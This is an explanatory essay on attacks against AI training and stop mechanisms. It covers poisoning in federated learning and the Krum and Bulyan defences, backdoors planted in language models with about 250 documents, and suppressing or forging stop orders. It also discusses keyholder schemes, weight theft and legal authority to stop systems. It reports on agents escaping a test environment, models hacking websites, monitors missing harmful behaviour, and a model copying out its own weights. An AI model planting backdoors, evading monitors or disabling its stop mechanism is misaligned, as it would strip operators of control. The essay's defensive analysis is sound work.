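An attacker can also target a system while its developer is still training it. Someone who supplies part of the training data can poison it, like the contractor whose examples taught a company's agent to misfile every message containing a certain word. When many machines train one model together, a malicious participant can instead send the others false results. Both attacks change the model's parameters, so any copy of the model is affected too.

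Some attackers only want the model to perform badly, which a developer will probably notice in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because the unwanted behaviour appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls the entrance to a building. The system works correctly for almost everyone, but it admits the attacker if she wears a particular piece of jewellery.

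### One participant can move an average anywhere

In joint training, a central server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant uses its own data to work out how the parameters should change and sends this update back. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, applies the result to the model and starts another round. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit ratings at WeBank among the uses of this method. The participants' data stay private, so the server cannot check whether an update came from genuine data.

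Suppose a model has a single parameter and five participants. Four are honest and send updates of 8, 10, 11 and 14, which average 10.75. The fifth wants the server to apply an update of −100. Five updates that average −100 must add up to −500, and the honest ones add up to 43, so the fifth participant sends −543. An attacker who could not see the other updates could not choose the average exactly but could still ruin the model. If she sent −1,000,000, the average would be about −200,000.

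Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a single malicious participant can produce any result it likes, however the participants are weighted, as long as each has some weight. Computer scientists call such participants "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. The term covers any arbitrary behaviour, including that of a broken machine.

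With one parameter, the server could use the median, which is 10 here. But an update for a real network contains millions of numbers or more, and there is no obvious way to order whole updates and take the middle one.

### How Krum chooses an update

The server could instead choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one malicious participant but fails against two who cooperate, because one can send an extreme update that moves the average to the other's update. Suppose five honest participants send 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14, one attacker sends 1,145 and another sends 200. The average of all seven is 200, and the total squared distance is smallest at the average, so the server chooses 200.

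Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, prevents this by ignoring distant updates. Let n be the number of participants and f the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. Each update V_i gets the score

s(i) = sum of ‖V_i − V_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates V_j nearest to V_i

where ‖V_i − V_j‖ is the distance between two updates. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example with five participants and one attacker, each score uses the two nearest updates:

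| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 and 11 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 10 | 11 and 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 11 | 10 and 8 (14 is equally near) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 14 | 11 and 10 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| −543 | 8 and 10 | 303,601 + 305,809 = 609,410 |

Krum chooses 10, which is close to the honest average.

The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so Krum tolerates one malicious participant out of five, two out of seven and 48 out of 100. It also requires the honest updates to be accurate enough:

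η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient, which every honest participant tries to estimate, and ‖g‖ is its length. The model has d parameters, and σ is the typical error of an honest update in each of them, so the update's typical overall error is √d · σ. The factor η depends on n and f. With one malicious participant out of five, η is about 4.2, so the typical overall error must be less than 24% of the gradient's length. With 12 out of 51, η is about 23.5 and the limit falls to roughly 4%. Participants can meet a stricter limit by using more data for each update, but halving the error takes four times as many examples.

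If both conditions hold, the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction. Under further technical assumptions, training then reaches a region where the gradient is small, so that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the model's error. In that region, the honest updates are too noisy relative to the gradient, and malicious participants can exploit this. The guarantee also does not ensure that the final model will be good.

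### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, who also worked on interruptible self-driving cars, soon helped to show how much this last gap matters. According to *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), a single malicious participant can steer Krum and similar rules to a useless model. The attacker's leeway grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each, for an overall distance of √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. An attacker who matches the average everywhere else can then move one parameter by nearly 10, almost a thousand times the normal variation, while keeping her update no farther from the average than an honest one.

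The paper's remedy, Bulyan, first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select plausible updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages the values closest to the median, which removes a single extreme value. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, which means seven for one attacker and 51 for 12.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, defeated both rules with small changes to many parameters. The example with one parameter shows why small changes can work. If the attacker sends 8.5 instead of −543, her update scores 2.5, the lowest of the five, so Krum applies it. Plain averaging would have given 10.3, much nearer to the honest average of 10.75.

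Baruch and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, 20% of the participants tried to spoil the model. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor that would make it assign any image with a bright square in one corner to a category they chose. The table includes trimmed mean, the median-based averaging that Bulyan uses in its second stage. Without an attack, the classifier was right 59.6% of the time, and the falls in the second column are relative to that figure.

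| Rule | Fall in accuracy under sabotage | Backdoor success on images with the square | Accuracy on ordinary images with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the small changes, while Krum often applied a malicious update in full. Averaging is still a poor defense because the crudest attack defeats it. Baruch and colleagues add that an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses could have one participant attack averaging and the rest attack the other rules.

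### Limits that apply to every rule

No rule can tolerate malicious participants once they make up half of the total, because the updates don't show which half is honest. The original Krum fell slightly short of this limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that reaches it, tolerating two malicious participants out of five instead of one.

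Some error is unavoidable even below that limit. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure it with a coefficient, κ* (kappa star). They take the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average, and divide it by the average squared distance of the honest updates from that same average. κ* is the largest value this ratio can reach in any situation. For every rule,

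κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With 100 participants, the minimum relative error is 0.125 if 10 are malicious, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. Because the error is relative to the differences between honest updates, an attacker can cause a larger error when those updates differ more. This is a problem for a keyboard company because its users all write differently.

Practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores instead of applying only one. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether such a rule is robust. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues published what they believe is the first proof that it is. For 51 participants, 12 of them malicious, their formulas give a κ* between about 1.8 and 5.3 for the version of MultiKrum that averages 39 updates, and between 1.8 and 8.4 for Krum. No rule can get below 0.44. MultiKrum therefore has a better guarantee,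 but these ranges don't show how much better it is in the worst case. MultiKrum can also keep a malicious update and drop an honest one. Given the updates 8, 8.5, 10, 11 and 14, it would drop the honest 14, keep the attacker's 8.5 and return an average of 9.4.

As with defences against prompt injection, researchers often test each defence by itself against a few attacks, which weakens the experimental evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. They also complain that researchers study false updates and poisoned data separately, although a server has to withstand both.

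### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

When a company trains a language model on its own machines, no outsiders take part in the training, but much of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison the model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

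Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. It also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

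Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents were not enough.

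For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which makes 250 documents seem modest.

Other experiments gave similar results for different behaviours. The team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. For the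 Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, and it did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model trained without the poisoned examples.

The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive a realistic version of the later stages, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also do not settle whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent that acts maliciously only in certain contexts, would take more examples.

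### Finding and removing a backdoor

Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, and guessing the trigger is rarely practical. Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion possible triggers, and a tester who tries a thousand a second needs about 32 years to try them all. If similar phrases have no effect, as in the fine-tuning experiment, the tester also gets no sign of being close.

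A developer who has the training data can search it for poison instead. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then study both the data and the finished model. False alarms also do less harm here than in an email filter, because a developer can discard thousands of harmless documents without much loss. Random gibberish should be easy to find, but a filter may miss poison that reads like normal text. Souly and colleagues also describe a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt even though neither appears in the training text, so filtering alone cannot rule out a backdoor. In joint training, the server cannot search the data.

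Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if no one has found it. The team taught the 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly reduced the attack's success rate. How fast the rate fell depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data, but three experiments were too few to show a pattern. An attacker can also design a backdoor to better withstand clean training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe Neurotoxin, an attack on joint training that places a backdoor in parameters that honest participants seldom change, so those participants' later updates are less likely to overwrite it.

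### A triggered failure to stop

A model with a backdoor could obey every stop order in testing but ignore one that comes with the trigger. For now, this is an inference from experiments on other behaviours. Souly and colleagues' triggers made models produce gibberish, German text or harmful answers, and the team did not study agents or stop orders.

The fine-tuning result makes the inference plausible. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a trigger switched off that refusal while leaving it intact the rest of the time. If a model stops on request because of similar training, the same method might switch that off too. Disabling the stopping behavior may be harder, because an agent would have to keep working sensibly after the trigger, which is more complicated than writing gibberish.

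Even 300 successful stop tests don't show whether a model will stop after seeing a trigger phrase that none of the tests included. An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor therefore has another reason to rely on measures that work without the model's cooperation, such as revoking a login.

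## Attacks on the means of stopping, and conflicts between the two goals

An operator can stop an agent by revoking its login, but only if the operator can reach the service that checks the login and that service can distinguish the operator from an impostor. An attacker can undermine either condition, so the stop mechanism must also withstand attack. Operators depend more on being able to stop an agent when the agent itself is more vulnerable to attack.

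### Attacks that also disable the stop

Once an attacker's text has reached the model, a stop order typed to the model may no longer work. A model that treats the attacker's instructions as the operator's may also treat the operator's real instructions as an attack. Sending the stop order to the harness avoids this problem. But if the agent has broad permissions, the attacker can use it to start a job that the harness does not track or to change files that the stop routine needs.

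The wholesaler's payment agent shows how much this can cost. Its duplicate payments lost $800 a minute, and an automatic block ended them after 16 minutes, for a total of $12,800. Suppose that an attacker causes the payments, and that one successful attack in 20 also disables the block, so that the agent runs for a whole day and loses $1,152,000. The average loss per successful attack is then

0.95 × $12,800 + 0.05 × $1,152,000 = $69,760

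More than four fifths of this average comes from the rare attacks that disable the block. A block that took one minute instead of 16 would lower the average only to $58,360, so the wholesaler should first put the block where the agent cannot reach it.

If a means of stopping an AI system still works during an attack, it can limit the damage after other defences have failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. By then, the contractors' route had been open for several weeks and had included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic could end the misuse because the model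 was still running on machines it controlled.

A model that is good at finding security flaws may find them in its own stop mechanism. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first escaped their test environment, and a developer has to assume that such agents could also attack a server that holds a stop routine. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that by the time agents do most of a developer's internal research and engineering, the developer's oversight and security measures should withstand agents that try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. The dangers they list include a monitoring model that fails to report another model's harmful behaviour, and code hidden on development servers, much as the Stuxnet malware hid its code from Iranian scientists. They also want developers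 to have a plan for restricting suspicious agents and, if necessary, shutting them down.

Such a plan depends on somebody noticing. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies partly on automated monitoring of the company's models' logged sessions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) replies that models in one of the company's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review after the events at OpenAI.

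### Suppressing a genuine order and forging a false one

An attacker can suppress a stop by preventing the operator from ordering it or by keeping the order from taking effect. An attacker can also forge a stop by making the mechanism act on an order that no authorized person gave.

An attacker can interfere before anyone decides to stop the agent, perhaps by deleting the alerts or sending so many false ones that staff ignore them all. Later, the attacker might block the network connection that carries the stop order, or corrupt the list of authorised people so that the mechanism rejects the operator.

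An attacker can benefit from forging a stop command even though the command only switches a system off. A thief might halt the agent that watches a company's security alerts and then break in, or a competitor might halt a rival's ordering system on its busiest day. To do this, the attacker could steal a credential or persuade an authorised employee that the agent is misbehaving. If the block is automatic, the attacker may not need to do either. For example, if the wholesaler's monitoring program blocks the bank login after 30 duplicate invoices, a supplier who sends 30 duplicates can stop payments to everyone.

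Defending against one of these attacks often makes the other easier. Giving more people a stop button makes a stop order harder to suppress but easier to forge. Extra checks on each order make forgery harder, but they also make a real order easier to suppress.

An attacker who forges an order to redirect an agent gains control of it, whereas a forged shutdown delays the operator's work. A company can therefore put a fairly loose check on a button that can only bring the agent to a safe state, and a strict check on any channel that can give it new instructions.

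### Three keyholders

A company can divide the power to stop an agent among several people. Suppose three people each hold a key. For each key, the probability is 0.05 that an attacker has stolen it or deceived its holder, and 0.1 that the holder is unreachable when the company needs to stop the agent. All of these events are independent.

| Who must agree | A false stop is possible | A needed stop fails |
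|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
| Any two | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
| All three | 0.05³ = 0.01% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |

The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the company needs to stop the agent once in a given period, and an attacker will forge a stop if they can. Requiring two keyholders instead of one lowers the probability of a false stop by 13.5 percentage points and raises that of a failed stop by 2.7. This is worthwhile unless a failed stop costs more than about five times as much as a false one. Requiring all three instead of two makes sense only if a false stop costs more than 34 times as much as a failed one. For the wholesaler, a false stop delays some payments, while a failed one loses $800 a minute, so any one keyholder should be able to stop the agent.

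The table's figures apply when compromised keyholders can forge a stop but will still help with a genuine one. If they also refuse to help with a genuine stop, each keyholder is unavailable with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. A needed stop then fails 0.3% of the time if any one keyholder can order it, 5.7% if two must agree and 37.5% if all three must.

Independence is a much less plausible assumption. The three keyholders probably log in through the same identity service, use the same phone network and receive the same phishing emails. The next table keeps each person's probabilities at 0.05 and 0.1, but part of each now comes from a shared cause. There is a 2% chance of an event that compromises all three keyholders at once, and a 2% chance of another that puts all three out of reach.

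| Who must agree | False stop, independent | False stop, shared cause | Failed stop, independent | Failed stop, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| All three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% | 24.1% |

Each extreme rule has lost most of its main advantage. Requiring all three keyholders is now hardly safer against forgery than requiring two, and letting any one of them stop the agent fails about 20 times as often as before. The real figures could be worse, because an attacker can choose when to strike. A probability of 0.1 that the company measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to a night when someone has just taken down its phone system.

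Security engineers try to make safeguards independent of one another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, requires network links between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the link's traffic. Similarly, a company could give its keyholders different login systems and phone networks, and perhaps choose one who works for another organisation.

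The draft also calls for dual authorisation of critical operations on the most sensitive models. Waiting for a second person's approval only delays the copying of a model's weights, but the same wait before stopping an agent lets the harm continue. A company can instead let any one keyholder pause the agent and require two to agree before it resumes. A forged pause then lasts only until two honest keyholders have spoken to each other.

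### Authenticating a stop order

A stop mechanism can use a digital signature to check who sent an order. The operator keeps a secret key that produces signatures, and the mechanism holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot produce them.

1. The operator writes an order that names the agent, the action and the time, and adds a number that no earlier order has used.
2. The operator's device signs the whole order with the secret key.
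3. The mechanism checks the signature. Any change to the order after signing makes this check fail.
4. The mechanism checks that the order is recent and that its number is new, and then halts the agent.

An attacker who had recorded last month's genuine stop order could send it again if orders didn't include a new number and the time. If they didn't include the agent's name, an order meant for a test agent could halt the one that pays suppliers.

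Ordinary software outside the model has to check the signature. A language model might get the arithmetic wrong, and it can't rely on text stating that the signature is valid, because an attacker could write the same text.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the key, but not that the right person used it or that nobody had deceived her. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND lists four ways to attack an access-control system itself: flaws in its encryption or authentication, deliberate backdoors, errors in its code, and theft of its secrets. The report is about the theft of models, but all four would also work against stop keys. RAND also warns about alternative routes with weaker checks. A telephone line for keyholders who have lost their keys would be one if whoever answers accepts a convincing story.

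Strict authentication can also block genuine orders. At RAND's highest security level, nobody can recover a lost key, and security takes priority over availability. This policy makes sense for model weights, where losing a key only locks people out, but losing the only stop key would leave the agent running. The same company may therefore need stricter rules for accessing its models than for halting them.

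Isolation creates a similar difficulty. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, which protects the stop mechanism from remote hackers. But it also prevents an authorised manager from sending a stop order from home. She has to reach somebody inside one of the secured sites or have the power cut.

### When contact is lost

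An attacker can block or imitate a stop order without breaking a signature by cutting the connection between the operator and the agent. If the agent keeps working without contact, this blocks every stop order. If the agent halts without contact, this has the same effect as forging a stop order.

One common design sends the agent's control software a signed message at regular intervals, confirming that the agent may continue. If the messages stop arriving, the software halts the agent. The designer has to decide how many missed messages to allow. With one message a minute and a 1% chance of losing each, a system that halts after a single miss will halt unnecessarily about 14 times a day. If it halts only after three misses in a row, unnecessary halts happen about once every two years, as long as the losses are independent. But an attacker who cuts the connection then has about three minutes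 before the agent halts, which would cost the wholesaler $2,400.

Message losses are rarely independent, because an outage that blocks one message usually blocks the next. A company should therefore check the limit against its own record of outages.

The agent's task determines what it should do after the limit. The wholesaler's agent can stop sending payments at once but keep reading invoices for an hour before the harness ends the run. An agent that regulates a cooling system might hand control to a basic thermostat that needs no network connection. A drone that is expected to lose contact behind a hill needs a longer limit and a place to land.

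The timer and the key that signs the messages both have to be outside the agent's reach. An agent that could use the key could authorise itself to continue indefinitely. An attacker may also have cut the connection in order to pose as the operator when it comes back, so the software should wait for a signed order before letting the agent resume any risky work.

### Genuine stop orders that look like attacks

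Some genuine requests to stop will come without a signature. Suppose an employee at the wholesaler notices the duplicate payments but has no key and cannot reach anyone who has one. She knows the agent reads the accounts department's email, so she writes to that address: "Stop all payments, something is wrong."

To protect agents against prompt injection, developers train models to give commands in outside text the lowest priority. The employee's message is a command in outside text, so the better this training has worked, the more likely the agent is to file her email and keep paying. Training the model instead to obey every request to stop, wherever it appears, would let any supplier halt the agent by adding a line to an invoice.

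An agent that judges each message by its likely origin still faces this conflict. If it receives 1,000 forged requests to stop for every genuine one, obeying them all is worthwhile only when ignoring a genuine request costs more than 1,000 times as much as a needless halt. If a needless halt costs $50 and ignoring the employee costs $36,000, which is only 720 times as much, the agent does better to ignore her. Obeying the requests would probably also increase the proportion that are forged, because attackers have little reason to forge requests that never work.

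A cheaper response improves the trade-off. The agent could hold back any payment it cannot reverse, alert a keyholder and otherwise continue. At $5 each, 1,000 false alarms would cost $5,000, far less than the $36,000 that a quick response to the employee's email might save. The harness would need to limit how many pauses one sender can cause, or an attacker could keep the agent waiting all day.

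Even this rule has to be narrow, because obeying requests such as "stop the nightly backup" or "stop checking this account for fraud" would help an attacker. An agent could give special treatment to requests that it pause its own irreversible actions, while treating requests to switch off protections like any other command in outside text.

Some defences leave no room for this kind of judgement. In CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, the planning model finishes its program before the agent reads any outside data. A stop request in that data cannot change the plan, whoever wrote it, so the operator has to stop the software that runs the program. Moving the stop out of the model settles the conflict for people who hold a key, but it doesn't help a bystander who sees the harm and has no key. Perez's theory of stopping treats whose knowledge counts and who may give the order as separate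 questions.

### Measuring both properties together

Some of the main experiments on each goal leave out the other. Leike and colleagues tested interruptibility and robustness to adversaries in separate grid worlds, so no agent had to stop while under attack. Google DeepMind's study of maths tasks included a shutdown notice but no attacker, and Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which had hundreds of attackers, did not test stop orders. Other researchers may have tested the two goals together, but nobody can infer the results of a combined test from these separate ones.

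Suppose an agent halts in 99% of ordinary tests, and attackers take control of it in 1% of attempts. Neither figure measures how often the agent halts after an attacker has taken control. The attack might have no effect on halting or prevent it entirely.

In a direct experiment, a tester would give the same agent the same task with and without a successful attack, and send a stop order at the same point in each run. The tester would record whether the agent halted, how long it took and what it did in the meantime. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, collecting 100 hijacked runs would take about 20,000 attempts. The tester could avoid most of these attempts by starting each hijacked run from a saved copy of an agent that has already accepted the attacker's instructions. If the agent halted in all 100 hijacked runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

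The experiment should also include forged stop orders. Without them, an agent that halts at any message containing the word "stop" would get a perfect score for obedience, and testers would not learn that a stranger can switch it off.

### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

A developer can revoke a customer's key or shut down its own servers, but neither affects a copy of the model on a thief's computer. The thief can run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. RAND reports that GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words.

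An agent with access to its own weights could also steal them by copying them to an outside server. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to prevent both kinds of theft before agents can rapidly improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities. Thiergart and colleagues classify a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, but their first draft includes no measures specifically for such models.

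RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on which attackers it should be able to keep out.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Example of an added measure | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than a password | None specified |
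| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

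Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The layers, like the keyholders, have to be independent, because eight layers that depend on one administrator's account can all fail together. RAND also stresses that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent guards and encryption can still have its model stolen if a less protected copy exists elsewhere.

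RAND based the levels largely on the judgement of experts, whom it interviewed and brought together in workshops. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps secure model weights by giving staff time to notice a theft and stop it. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 185 days at one megabit per second. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A limit of one megabit per second allows only about 20,000 words of text per second, so a developer could impose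 it more easily on a research system than on a popular chatbot.

### What developers claimed in 2026

Chaver, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's report in their safety policies, which makes it a voluntary industry standard. Citing a security level does not show that a developer has reached it. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires protection against insiders. It recommends that the industry protect against everyone up to and including the chief executive, and it names SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outsider's commentary, estimates that the leading companies are actually at roughly SL3, which would not be enough against a state.

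In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable future models.

Anthropic argues in its August 2026 report that it would catch a model that copied itself out, and that the harm would probably be limited. Thezvi finds neither claim convincing. He doubts that Anthropic can reliably prevent future models from escaping and sees no reason to assume that little harm would follow if its most capable internal model got out.

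Outsiders have difficulty checking such claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. Protecting the weights may not be enough, because a thief with enough computing power could use a developer's unpublished methods to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Some take only a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting how fast data can leave would not stop them.

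Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. They leave open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

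## Who may order a stop: laws and documented cases

A stop mechanism is of little use if nobody has the authority to use it, or if those who do cannot tell when a stop is justified. Perez therefore asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what people can technically interrupt, who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Somebody must also decide when the system may restart after a stop. Anyone present at an escalator may press the stop button based on what they see, but few laws on AI are as clear about who may order a stop and on what evidence.

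### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, both versions of the same model, because of an order from the US government. Anthropic had provided Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. It had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

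On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. The order was an export control, the kind of rule governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreign users. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

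Outsiders can hardly judge who was right. The government did not publish the order, so accounts of its wording rely largely on Anthropic's statement. A government may have good reason to stop a model before it causes harm, but this depends on how much the bypass would help an attacker who could also use other models. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding that would help assess this.

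Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated the fix. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. No law had set these conditions. OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, under protest, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements.

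### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public register of reported harms and near harms, to find out what happens when AI systems cause harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using rules Perez had fixed beforehand. For each incident, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by further rules or his own judgement, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

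Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. In 76 of the other 241, the company itself decided to stop the system, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, ended only 32 incidents.

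Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm, so the 80% does not mean that four out of five attempts to stop a system fail. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. The database also collects cases that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a system that somebody quietly halted before it did any damage.

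Perez did not classify a stop as impossible in any of the incidents. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
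| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |

The first four rows divide the 632 cases by harm, and the last three divide the same cases by how independently the system acted. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it. A 2016 crash is an example of missing technology. A Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky. The car's makers would have had to develop better hazard detection for the car to stop in time.

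The result for informational harms depends heavily on one rule. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority, because the main gap was the lack of a legal duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases classified as missing authority. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, the share with missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. In a milder check, Perez reversed only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, and the share fell to 68%.

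The result for agents is based on only 35 incidents. Among the 30 with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents built on language models. The physical harms also include cases in which a chatbot contributed to self-harm or gave dangerous medical advice.

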